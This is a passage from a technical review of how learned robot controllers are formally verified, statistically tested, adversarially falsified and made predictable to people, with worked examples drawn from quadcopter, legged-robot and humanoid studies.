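| System | Source | State dimension | Controller network | Time covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter moving in a vertical plane | Nath and colleagues | 6 | 2 hidden layers of 8 | 5 s | 123 s on average |
| Quadcopter moving in three dimensions | Nath and colleagues | 12 | 2 hidden layers of 8 | 5 s | 2,153 s |
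| Arm with 10 joints | Shen and Chou | 40 | None mentioned | 1 s | 0.05 s |
| Six quadcopters linked by spring-like forces | Shen and Chou | 72 | None mentioned | 2 s | 0.20 s |

The swarm has six times as many state variables as the single quadcopter but took a tiny fraction of the time, so the number of state variables evidently isn't the only thing that determines how long a proof takes. However, the two tests used different methods, and Shen and Chou's description of the arm and swarm tests mentions no neural controller. The arm and swarm rows are evidence that software can quickly compute how large sets of states evolve under smooth physics, but not that it can verify a system controlled by a large neural network.

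The swarm's bounds were also fairly tight. On average, the computed range for each position was 37% wider than the range covered by 100,000 simulated flights. The arm's bounds were looser. The computed sideways range of its hand was 75% wider than the simulated one, and still 53% wider after the researchers cut the starting box into 512 pieces. The true excess is probably somewhat smaller, because simulations can miss the extremes.

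Chaudhury and colleagues' drone proof covers 20 steps of 0.4 seconds, or 8 seconds, for a system with 6 state variables. Their model treats the drone as a point with drag that can accelerate in any direction. A real quadcopter has to tilt before it can move sideways, so their model is an easier system than the 12-dimensional one in the table.

### A small controller around a large planner

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can use it for a task that does not need verification. Nath and colleagues did this with generative motion planners, large networks that propose a whole path at once and can take images or written instructions as input.

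Their method takes one path proposed by the planner and treats it as fixed. A second, small network receives the gaps between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path, and steers the robot back towards the path. The reachability tool analyses this small network together with the physics. It treats all 100 control steps as one calculation, which keeps the links between steps. If the resulting tube of states avoids every obstacle and ends inside the goal, the path goes into a library. The researchers repeat this with other proposed paths.

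When the robot runs, the planner proposes a new path, and the software picks the closest match in the library. The planner influences where the robot goes but never controls it directly. The proof does not depend on how the planner works, or even on whether its proposals are sensible.

In one simulated test, a general-purpose vision-language model was the planner for a wheeled vehicle. When the vehicle followed the model's proposals directly, only 16% of 50 trials were safe. With the library, Nath and colleagues certified every starting state in the chosen region. Another planner was trained specifically to produce paths for the planar quadcopter. Of its 126 proposals, 78.5% were safe when the quadcopter followed them without correction, and 94.4% were safe when the small network steered. The library raised this to 100%, partly because it discards every path the tool can't certify.

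This arrangement also lets people inspect in advance every path the robot can follow, along with the tube around it. But it makes the robot less flexible, because a certified path is valid only for particular starting states and obstacles. Checking stored tubes against a new arrangement of obstacles took only about 0.12 seconds in one test, but certifying a new path for the three-dimensional quadcopter takes 36 minutes, which is too long for a robot that has just met an unexpected obstacle.

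The same paper shows why the researchers kept the steering network so small. When they analysed a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed close together.

### How far this is from a walking robot

Comparisons of network size are often misleading because some sources count neurons and others count parameters. Neurons are the units in a network's layers. Parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between neurons, and they far outnumber the neurons. Nath and colleagues, for example, write that verification tools can handle a few hundred neurons, but they describe large planners as having millions of parameters in one place and millions of neurons in another.

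The Go2 walking policy of Kordos and colleagues has 896 hidden neurons and about 260,000 parameters. Chaudhury and colleagues' drone controller has 96 hidden neurons and, counted from its layer sizes, about 2,600 parameters. The walking policy therefore has about nine times as many hidden neurons and a hundred times as many parameters. Frey and colleagues put locomotion networks in general below 10 million parameters. That limit is well below the size of a language model but far above the size of the controllers in these proofs.

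Even a much smaller walking network would be hard to verify. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 18 position variables, including those for its body's position and orientation, and 18 speeds, so its state has 36 dimensions. If the policy has a memory, the proof must track that too, which adds 512 numbers for the LSTM network in *SleepWalking*. If the policy receives a terrain map, the proof must also cover every terrain the robot might meet. At 50 cycles a second, five seconds of walking takes 250 steps, each of which can add slack.

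Contact is probably the largest obstacle, because the equations change whenever a foot lands. A box of states may include some in which the foot is already on the ground and others in which it is still in the air, so the tool must follow both cases and then every combination that branches from them. Shen and Chou say their method still has trouble with systems of this kind. Such systems are a minority even among benchmarks for general verification tools. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on systems with nonlinear dynamics covers seven problems, and only two involve any switching.

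In their review, Frey and colleagues treat the certification of legged-robot policies as an open problem and describe a substantial gap between what these robots can do and what anyone can formally guarantee. One difficulty is defining a safe state when the robot can't measure everything that matters, such as the grip of the floor.

The review mentions some progress on navigation. Researchers have used barrier functions to guide two-legged robots. They have also used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a robot can still avoid danger, to reduce safety violations by four-legged robots, though this does not prove that no violations will happen.

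A proof for a walking robot may still be possible despite these obstacles. An engineer might prove something narrower, for example that the network never commands a joint beyond a certain angle, or that a simplified model of the body stays inside a corridor if the legs follow their commands to within a stated error. Applying the second proof to the real robot would require evidence that its legs stay within that error.

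### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers a model of the robot, and some errors in the model matter more than others. The staircase robot's barrier still holds if the wheels slip and the robot travels up to twice as far in each step as the model predicts, so the robot never comes closer than half a metre to the edge. But the proof also assumes a perfect sensor. If the distance sensor reads 10 centimetres too long, the network commands relu(x − 0.4), and the robot creeps forward until it is only 40 centimetres from the edge, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

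Engineers can include sensor errors and disturbances in the set W if they know how large these can be. Nath and colleagues assume known limits on the disturbances. The guarantee is false for the real robot if the limits are too narrow, but setting them too wide makes the boxes too large to prove anything.

Shen and Chou's planning guarantees apply to a neural network model learned from data, not directly to the physical system. Shen and Chou suggest measuring the model's errors and widening the sets to account for them, for instance with conformal prediction, which would make the guarantee probabilistic. A developer who wants a proof for a real robot usually has to accept a step like this, because no model matches the physics exactly.

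The specification for the proof also comes from people. Nath and colleagues tested their method on a physical wheeled robot, with Gemini 2.5 Pro planning from a photograph and a written instruction. In one test, the robot had to drive over a food item on its way to the target and treat the other objects as obstacles, and it stayed within the computed tube. The proof covers the robot's motion around the obstacles it was given. If the language model had mistaken another object for food, the robot could have driven over that object and the certificate would still have been valid.

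## Testing a controller and searching for its failures

Testing a controller on a physical robot avoids the main weakness of a proof, which is its reliance on a model of the physics. An engineer runs the controller, counts the failures and reports a success rate. But that rate covers only the runs that took place, and a site manager wants to know about future runs.

### What a clean record supports

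If a robot fails each independent trial with probability p, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. This rate is close to 3/n when n is more than a few dozen.

| Trials without a failure | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
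|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A robot that completes 1,000 trials without failing could still have a failure rate of three in a thousand. At that rate, a robot that climbs the stairs at a plant 100 times a day would fail about once every three days.

Papers calculate such bounds in different ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 83.2% as the lowest plausible success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. This is lower than the 86.1% from the formula above because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses another standard method, the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 72 to 100% for 10 successes in 10 trials.

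*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to training that exposed simulated robots to dangerous situations more often. The team works for ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robots. On real stairs, the robot hit its lower legs in 33 of 50 trips up and down with the old policy and in none of 50 with the new one. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck, although the team tested the policies one after the other instead of mixing the order. But 50 trips without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate as high as 5.8%. The new policy completed all 50 trips and the old one completed 49, which is no evidence that the new policy completes trips more reliably.

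Telling two controllers apart can take hundreds of trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), studies of robot arms and hands are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the same field, describes one research team's stricter protocol of 50 hardware trials per task, policy and condition, in random order and without the testers knowing which policy is running.

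Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed to compare robots. In one comparison that the survey describes, 18 trials with a continuous score could establish a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. This saves time when testers want to know which robot gets further through a task. It is less useful for studying rare falls, because nearly every run gets full marks.

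Tests of walking humanoids can be even smaller. In *RPL* (2026), a Unitree G1 completed a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 31 to 83%. It succeeded in three of five attempts both with and without a 2-kilogram load, but that is too few attempts to tell whether the load matters. The paper also lists the failures, and two of the four happened on the stepping stones, which may be more useful to someone planning a route than the overall success rate.

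### Which runs count, and under what conditions

A success rate also depends on which runs the researchers include. *ReLoco* (2026) lists every attempt from tests in which people disturbed a humanoid while it stood, walked or ran. The robot kept or resumed its commanded motion in all 20 "evaluable" walking and running trials, but this count leaves out one other attempt, which ended when the robot's hardware protection was triggered. Hardware protection also ended 8 of the 47 standing attempts. An engineer studying the policy has a reason to exclude those runs, but a customer whose robot has stopped working would probably count them.

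All these bounds assume that future runs resemble the tested ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining performance as an average over a stated distribution of environments. A robot that moves to another building may face a different distribution, in which case its old confidence interval no longer applies.

A policy that almost never fails in easy tests can fail often in harder ones. Ovinnikov and colleagues tested their standard stair-climbing policy in six simulated settings, each with faster commands and harder stairs than the one before. Its success rate was 99.99% in the easiest setting, 90% in the fourth and 58% in the hardest.

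Trials may not be independent either. *Physical AI* points out that they can share a set-up, an operator or a single long session. A thousand runs in one afternoon on one dry floor provide plenty of evidence about how the controller performs on that floor, but very little about how it performs on other floors.

### The ETH Zurich search for failures

Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that a controller can have no failures in testing and still have one that a computer finds every time. They began with a simple policy that made a simulated four-legged robot walk forwards on flat ground at 0.4 metres a second. The policy had no terrain sensor and no memory.

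They first gave it four standard push tests, with forces on the body of up to 100 newtons along each axis. One test applied a constant push. In two others the push changed every two seconds, with random strength in one and maximum strength in the other. The last applied a single knock lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. (It isn't clear whether each test had 1,000 trials or all four shared them. The upper bound for each test is 0.3% in the first case and about 1.2% in the second.)

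The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, which observed the robot and chose the pushes. The adversary lost points for every moment the robot stayed upright. It had the same limit on force and made the robot fall in every trial.

These two results do not contradict each other. The push tests sampled a few simple patterns, while the adversary could change its push in every control cycle in response to the robot's movements. As a rough illustration, suppose a fall required ten pushes in a row, each from the right one of eight directions. A random sequence would be right about once in a billion tries, so 1,000 random trials would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The real tests may not have been able to produce the damaging sequence, because a push that changes every two seconds cannot follow a robot's steps. The bound of 3/n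 applies only to the kinds of pushes the testers sampled.

### A hundred people try to make it fall

Shi and colleagues also tested whether people could find the weakness. They recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, taught them the controls and gave each five minutes with the simulated robot. The volunteers used joysticks to push its body and change its sideways and turning commands, and three of them made it fall.

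To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained an adversary that could not see the robot's joint readings and could act only five times a second. It made the robot fall after 1.4 seconds on average. The three successful volunteers took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds.

The comparison is still uneven, because the adversary practised over a long training run and the volunteers had five minutes. An engineer who worked on one robot for a month might do much better. But the experiment fits what happened when people checked formal specifications. A person who tries a few plausible pushes and sees the robot recover has good reason to feel reassured, and in this case 97 of 100 people would have been wrong.

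### Small errors that work together

The policy of Miki and colleagues was a harder target because it has a terrain map and a memory, and has been used in difficult conditions outdoors. Here the adversary could alter the operator's commands and the robot's estimate of its own tilt, within limits on the size and speed of the changes. On the physical ANYmal, on flat ground, tilt errors of up to 3 degrees combined with changing commands made the robot lose its balance, and the team stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the tilt errors down to 2 degrees or less, the robot stayed up. Both results matched the simulation.

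In simulation, the researchers compared three kinds of disturbance: changed commands, tilt errors and small forces on the feet. Within the limits they set, no single kind made the robot fall, but every combination of two or three did. An engineer who tested each kind separately, which is normally good practice for finding causes, would have found no failures.

The experiment can't show how often such a sequence occurs in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible, and they have some support for this. They compared the robot's tilt estimate with a motion-capture system while it walked on a flat indoor floor, and the error reached almost 3 degrees. But this supports only the size of the errors. The adversary also chose their timing, together with the commands, according to what the robot was doing. A noisy sensor and a careless operator don't coordinate like that, so the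 real frequency could be very low.

The same method also made a simulated Unitree A1 fall when a model predictive controller was running it, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

### What retraining repaired

Engineers can train a controller on the failures they find. Shi and colleagues continued training the Miki policy in simulation, with a 5% chance that a robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the chance low because too many encounters with the adversary can make a policy overcautious.

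The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved policy. These could not make the robot fall even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, either in simulation or on the physical robot, which an operator was also pushing. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance and the retrained one reacted better. Retraining had almost no effect on ordinary walking, with the average speed error changing by no more than 0.008 metres a second across four kinds of terrain.

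Retraining a controller to fix one weakness can leave a similar one in place. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a simple policy without sideways pushes. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot coped better with those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. The robot improved in both directions only after another round of retraining. Each search tends to settle on one strategy, and Shi and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. They also did not alter the 208 terrain readings.

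Retraining doesn't always help this much. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), training against an adversary raised a two-legged robot's mean time to fall under constant pushes by about 15%. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies adversarial training to humanoid motion skills. Its adversary disturbs both sensor readings and motor commands, and learns to time its disturbances to do the most harm.

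### Falsification

The ETH Zurich study is an example of falsification because its aim was to find a single failure. If the specification is an STL formula, software can use the robustness score to guide the search. It tries a scenario, computes the score, and moves towards scenarios with lower scores until one scores below zero. For "always stay upright", it is better to continue searching from a run in which the robot nearly tipped over than from one in which it barely swayed.

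Falsification scales much further than proof because the software only has to run the controller and check the outcome. The number of weights, the memory and the contacts with the ground cause a lot of trouble for reachability tools but hardly affect falsification. However, as Manganaris and colleagues stress, a search that finds no failures doesn't guarantee that there are none, because it may have missed them.

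A search also needs a simulator that can produce the failure. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural-network simulators trained on recordings of an ANYmal D robot. The recordings had 10,000 rows of data and no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes when run inside them, but in all 80 episodes in an ordinary physics simulator. Anyone searching the learned simulators for falls would have concluded that the policies were safe.

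Falls are also hard to model in ordinary simulators. Dao and Fern tried to adapt one to a humanoid called Digit, which kept falling when it walked backwards. They found that falls are so chaotic that runs with similar endings can look quite different before then. They could also easily make the simulated robot fall by changing the physics in ways unrelated to the real cause.

One remedy is to use a simulator to help choose tests, then run them on the real robot to see which ones fail. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for commands that a physical Unitree Go2 would follow badly. Each command consisted of two speeds and a turning rate. Of the 30 real trials allowed, 10 used random commands. Software chose the other 20 in batches of five, using simulator runs and a correction learned from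 the real results so far, and favoring commands unlike those already tried.

About 60% of the new method's tests counted as failures, compared with 50% for an earlier method, a difference within the margin of error. The difference was clearer for severe failures, which made up about 20% of the new method's tests and none of the earlier method's. The researchers ran each method only twice on the robot, so this is early evidence. The software was looking for commands that would make the Go2 fail, so the 60% doesn't measure how often the robot fails in normal use.

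### Estimating how rare a failure is

The simplest way to estimate how often a known failure will happen is to simulate many ordinary runs and count the failures, but rarer failures require more runs. Estimating a probability p to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100/p runs, so a one-in-a-million fall requires about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is how often condition x occurs in reality and q(x) is how often the simulator produces it, then

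failure rate = average of (1 if the run fails, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose that one floor tile in 1,000 is oily and that a robot falls on a tenth of the oily tiles and never on dry ones. The true rate is one fall in 10,000 tiles, so simulating 10,000 ordinary tiles would give about one fall, and quite possibly none. If an engineer makes half of the 10,000 tiles oily instead, the robot falls about 500 times. Each fall then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a fall. The estimated rate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, which is one in 10,000, with an uncertainty of about 4%.

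In this example, an unusual condition and an unusual outcome have to coincide, which is how *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) defines a rare failure. The paper presents a falsification method that steers a generative model towards failures, and shows that this steering is a form of importance sampling. Much of the same method can therefore be used both to search for failures and to estimate their frequency. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also uses importance sampling, to certify how likely a system is to fail from a given set of starting states.

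*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An engineer might estimate how often the robot tilts by more than 10 degrees, how often such a tilt grows to 20 degrees, and how often a 20-degree tilt ends in a fall. If each probability is one in 100, the probability of a fall is their product, one in a million. In the ideal case, 30,000 runs at each stage would give the same 10% precision as 100 million runs without the stages. Real studies need more runs because those at later stages are generated from earlier ones and resemble each other.

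Unlike falsification, these methods estimate a failure rate, but the estimate depends on p(x), which has to be measured in the real world. If the engineer assumes that one tile in 1,000 is oily and the real figure is one in 100, the robot will fall ten times as often as estimated, however many runs the engineer simulates. The ETH Zurich study also lacks p(x). To estimate the risk from its adversary's sequences, someone would have to record tilt errors and commands over many hours of ordinary work and find out how often harmful combinations occur. The methods can also miss an entire kind of failure, such as a collapse caused by a motor cutting out, because the robot may never pass through the 10-degree stage.

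### How often robots fall in use

For a robot at work, falls per hour or per kilometre are easier to interpret than falls per trial. The 3/n rule still applies if falls happen at a constant average rate, so T hours without a fall are compatible with a rate of up to 3/T per hour. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports what it calls a long-duration test, in which a humanoid walked over stairs and flat ground for 4 minutes without falling. On its own, that result is compatible with up to 45 falls per hour.

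Laboratories get much more experience from simulation than from hardware. *SafeMind* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, uses more than 20,000 simulated episodes and just over 120 hardware runs. Even if none of the hardware runs had failed, 120 runs would be too few to rule out a failure rate of about 2.5%.

Independent failure figures from ordinary work are hard to find, and the best public evidence for humanoids comes from a race. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that 6 of 21 robots finished the 2025 half-marathon in Beijing. If the robots dropped out at a constant rate, that would be one race-ending failure about every 17 kilometres. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026) adds that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout.

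The 2026 humanoid half-marathon had more than 100 teams, and the winner's time of 50 minutes and 26 seconds beat the human world record. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the robots ran autonomously. It also reports that robots crashed throughout the race and that teams could pick them up afterward, so a finishing time doesn't show that a robot finished without falling.

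News reports disagree about which robot fell near the finish line. *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (ECNS, 2026) and *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record* (Jacobs, 2026) attribute the fall to the winner. *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (ABC Color, 2026) attributes it to a remote-controlled robot from the same company, which finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds but did not win because of the scoring rules. Whichever robot it was, one fall in 21 kilometres is compatible with an average rate anywhere from one fall every 4 kilometres to one every 830.

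Robot makers have far more data. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* reports that its four-legged Spot robots have walked more than 250,000 kilometres in total. That shows extensive use, but measuring reliability would also require a count of falls and a definition of what counts as one. In OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are learning to fall well*, Pras Velagapudi, technology chief at the humanoid maker Agility, describes falls as an expected part of real work.

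A customer could ask for a limit such as one fall per 1,000 hours. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the maker would need 3,000 hours of work in similar conditions without a fall. One robot working eight hours a day would take just over a year, and ten robots would take about five and a half weeks. If the maker then retrains the policy, the old hours no longer directly support the claim. *Physical AI* notes that even changing the control rate or the length of the observation history alters the system under test.

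## Helping people predict a learned controller

A site manager can use a failure rate to estimate how often a robot is likely to fall, but not to predict which side of a pallet it will walk around. People who work near a robot have to anticipate what it will do in situations they have not seen. Researchers have tried to teach people how a particular policy behaves and to build robots whose movements are easier to anticipate. The experiments with people described here used grid worlds, simulated robots and robot arms, and none had participants predict the movements of a legged robot.

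### Teaching a policy with examples

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) reports earlier findings that a list of numerical rewards overwhelms people when the task is complex. An alternative is to show them the robot acting in several situations and let them work out what it is trading off.

Each demonstration rules out some possible trade-offs. Suppose that every move costs a taxi robot one point and every muddy square costs it m extra points. If the robot makes two extra moves to avoid one muddy square, m must be at least 2. If it later crosses one muddy square to save four extra moves, m is at most 4. Someone who has understood both demonstrations perfectly still can't tell whether the robot will cross two muddy squares or make six extra moves to avoid them, because that depends on whether m is above or below 3. In general, let μ* be the counts of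 moves, muddy squares and other features on the robot's path, μ the same counts for another path, and w the reward for each feature. If the robot always takes the best path, a demonstration shows that

w · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0

A good lesson uses demonstrations that rule out the wrong values people are likely to believe.

Narayan taught 39 online participants two policies of this kind. One controlled a taxi that delivered a package on a 4 by 3 grid, and the other controlled a robot on a 6 by 5 grid that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Coloured shapes stood for mud and other features so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of them. Participants watched demonstrations, predicted the robot's path on new maps, and saw the correct path whenever they were wrong. A control group of 14 did only this. Another 13 also explained their predictions in writing. The remaining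 12 saw an incorrect example, usually the most common mistake from an earlier study, and had to explain and correct it.

Neither technique significantly improved predictions. Everyone took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 people took a second 24 to 36 hours later. The p-values for the effect on the number of correct paths were 0.53 and 0.87. The task mattered more, at least on the first test. Participants did much better on that test with the taxi than with the skateboard robot, whose competing routes had more similar costs.

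The abstract nevertheless claims that the techniques help people remember a policy. The two groups that wrote explanations improved between the tests while the control group got worse, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people who explained only their own predictions did not come back, compared with two from each of the other groups, so that group's improvement may partly reflect who returned. The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Narayan estimates that a larger study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

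Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted better than people who copied the demonstrations or restated the goal. This reasoning may improve predictions, or people who are good at such puzzles may tend to reason this way.

The evidence for simpler teaching methods is stronger. Narayan reports that, in larger experiments with the same kind of task, Michael Lee and colleagues improved people's predictions by ordering lessons from easy to hard and giving feedback on practice tests. Even then, there seemed to be a limit to how well people could predict complicated policies.

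I doubt these lessons would work as well for a walking policy. The taxi's reward has a handful of features, while Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward for the Go1 has 19 terms. The taxi also always takes the best path for its reward, so someone who has inferred the reward can work out the path. A walking policy may have settled on a gait that isn't the best for its reward, as Choi and colleagues' humanoids did, so inferring the reward would not be enough to predict the gait.

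### What people assume about a learning robot

People also bring their own theories about what a robot is doing. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied these theories by showing people videos of agents at different stages of training. They first interviewed nine people about an agent learning to cross a grid of ice and holes. They then collected 816 written answers from 34 people who watched a cleaning robot on a grid and a simulated arm pushing a box of medicine across a table.

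Participants explained the behaviour in terms of the robot's goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning. Some explanations went beyond anything in the training. One participant inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Someone who believes this about a real robot might expect it to avoid every hazard, including those its reward does not account for.

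The questions probably encouraged such answers, because the interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the later questionnaire included a question about what goals the robot had. Some people still answered that it had none. Participants were fairly good at judging the robots' progress. They noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the arm later overtook it, which matched the rewards the two robots received. But participants were not asked to predict what a robot would do next, so the study can't show whether the theories helped or misled them.

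### Spotting an update that makes a robot worse

Someone who has learned to predict a robot may have to start again when its policy changes after deployment. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested the easier task of judging whether a new policy was better than the old one.

The researchers analysed data from 280 people who coached an agent on a grid with lava and coloured balls worth different numbers of points. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and software then proposed a replacement from a small set of trained policies, choosing the one that best matched the corrections. Participants were warned that an update could make the agent worse. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores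 differed most. A control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

The table compares the groups that saw the same board and the board with the largest difference. The researchers averaged each policy's score over 18 boards to decide which was better overall.

| Measure | Same board | Board with largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice for that board, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
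| Correct choice overall, when the update did harm | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Average satisfaction with the explanation | 4.98 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of the agent's skill, from 1 to 7 | 3.13 | 3.64 |

People who saw the same board did worse than chance at rejecting harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps, which resembles the bias towards approval in the 2023 experiment on temporal logic. The demonstrations may also have misled people, because an update can improve the agent on the board that a person has just corrected but make it worse on most of the others. The person then sees a real improvement and approves the update.

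Seeing the board with the largest difference raised the success rate by 31 percentage points. The analysis seems to treat every choice as independent, although each person made up to five. Its p-values are therefore probably too small, but an increase this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The two groups were about equally satisfied, so the gap would not have shown up in satisfaction scores. People who saw the same board even agreed more strongly that the explanation showed how their feedback had changed the agent. A company that chose its explanations by customer survey could therefore pick the one that leaves customers worse at spotting a harmful update. Trust was measured separately, by letting participants choose whether to play for a bonus themselves or have the agent play. Those who had seen the largest differences chose the agent most often, but this was clearly significant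 only in comparison with the random-board group.

A developer could use the same idea for a walking robot by running both policies over many simulated terrains and showing customers the terrain where the policies differ most. The developer would need a score that reflects what the customer wants. Solomon and colleagues had one because they told every participant what each ball was worth. The chosen terrain could also mislead customers, since a policy that does much better there but slightly worse on all 17 others may be the worse choice.

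### Policy summaries and counterfactual explanations

Nobody has time to watch thousands of hours of simulated walking. A policy summary is a short selection of moments meant to show how the policy behaves. Solomon and colleagues describe an early method, Highlights, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018 and which selects moments using the agent's own estimates of how valuable each action is. A simple version measures the importance of a state x as

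importance(x) = value of the best action − value of the worst action

For a cleaning robot at the top of a staircase, the best action might be worth 80 points and the worst 0, so the moment scores 80. In the middle of an empty hall, the values might be 80 and 79, so the moment scores 1 and the summary leaves it out. The owner learns how the robot behaves near stairs but sees little of what it does for most of the day.

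Later methods show moments where two policies disagree. Solomon and colleagues, for example, showed the board with the largest difference and found that this can help people choose between two policies. They did not test whether it helps people predict individual actions.

Highlights fits a grid world better than a walking robot. The taxi has six possible actions, so software can compare them all, while a walking policy chooses 12 joint angles from a continuous range. Also, PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not of individual actions. A developer would need another measure of importance, such as how close the robot came to falling.

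A counterfactual explanation compares what the robot did with something it could have done instead, for example, "The robot went left because the right-hand path would have taken six seconds longer." People who ask why a robot did something often want to know why it did not do what they expected, and this kind of explanation answers that question. Michael Lee and colleagues used the same reasoning to design lessons, choosing demonstrations that contrast with the path a human learner would probably have predicted.

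Explaining a robot's action by comparing it with an alternative can give a false picture of how a reactive policy works. Suppose a technician asks why a Go2 robot stepped left, and software outputs the explanation that the robot would have slipped if it had stepped right. The software found this by simulating the step to the right, but the policy selected the left step without comparing the two. The explanation may still help the technician predict the next step, but only if the simulator models the floor accurately and the policy reliably avoids slippery steps.

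*ReShap* (2026), a study of agents that play Atari games, describes separate tasks for prediction and trust. In one, people see a moment from a game and an interpretable version of the agent's policy, and work out the agent's next action. In another, they watch clips and rate how much they trust the agent. If the interpretable version only approximates the original network, someone can follow it perfectly and still be wrong about what the original will do, so the match between the two also needs checking.

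### Predictable motion and legible motion

Engineers can change how the robot moves instead of teaching people about it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

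Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned both into formulas. They assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and write C for the cost the observer has in mind, such as the length of the path. A path ξ then has the score

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest path is the most predictable one. For legibility, the observer compares the possible goals, given the part of the path seen so far. If we keep only the cheapest way to reach each goal, a simplification of their formula, the probability of a goal is proportional to

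P(goal) × exp(−cheapest cost from here to the goal) / exp(−cheapest cost from the start to the goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. A legible motion makes this probability high for the true goal early on.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at the edge of a table. A red cup and a green cup stand 60 centimetres ahead of it, the red one 10 centimetres to the left and the green one 10 centimetres to the right. The robot is reaching for the green cup, but the observer at first thinks both cups are equally likely. The cost is the length of the path in centimetres. The table below compares a straight path with two that first swing to the right, and gives the probabilities when the hand has moved 15 centimetres forward.

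| Path of the hand | Total length | Probability of green cup | Predictability compared with straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 60.8 cm | 75% | 1 |
| Through a point 10 cm to the right | 63.0 cm | 99% | 0.11 |
| Through a point 20 cm to the right | 71.1 cm | over 99.9% | 0.00003 |

The gentle bend makes the goal almost certain after a quarter of the forward distance, but someone who already knew the goal would find it odd. The robot should move differently depending on what the person knows. The straight path is better if a colleague has just asked for the green cup, but the bend could prevent a collision if the colleague is about to reach for one of the cups too.

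The formula rates the wide swing as the most legible of the three, but in tests with novices, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration helped only up to a point. Beyond that, people became confused and less confident about the robot's goal. Someone who sees the hand swing far to the right may decide that it isn't reaching for either cup. The researchers therefore limited how unpredictable the motion could be.

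The 2014 experiments used a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Most later work has also used robot arms. *Through the Clutter* (2024) tests legible motion on a real arm, with people watching in person, in both tidy and cluttered scenes. In a cluttered scene, an exaggerated movement away from one object may point towards another. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is, since a robot has no reason to exaggerate when there is only one cup on the table.

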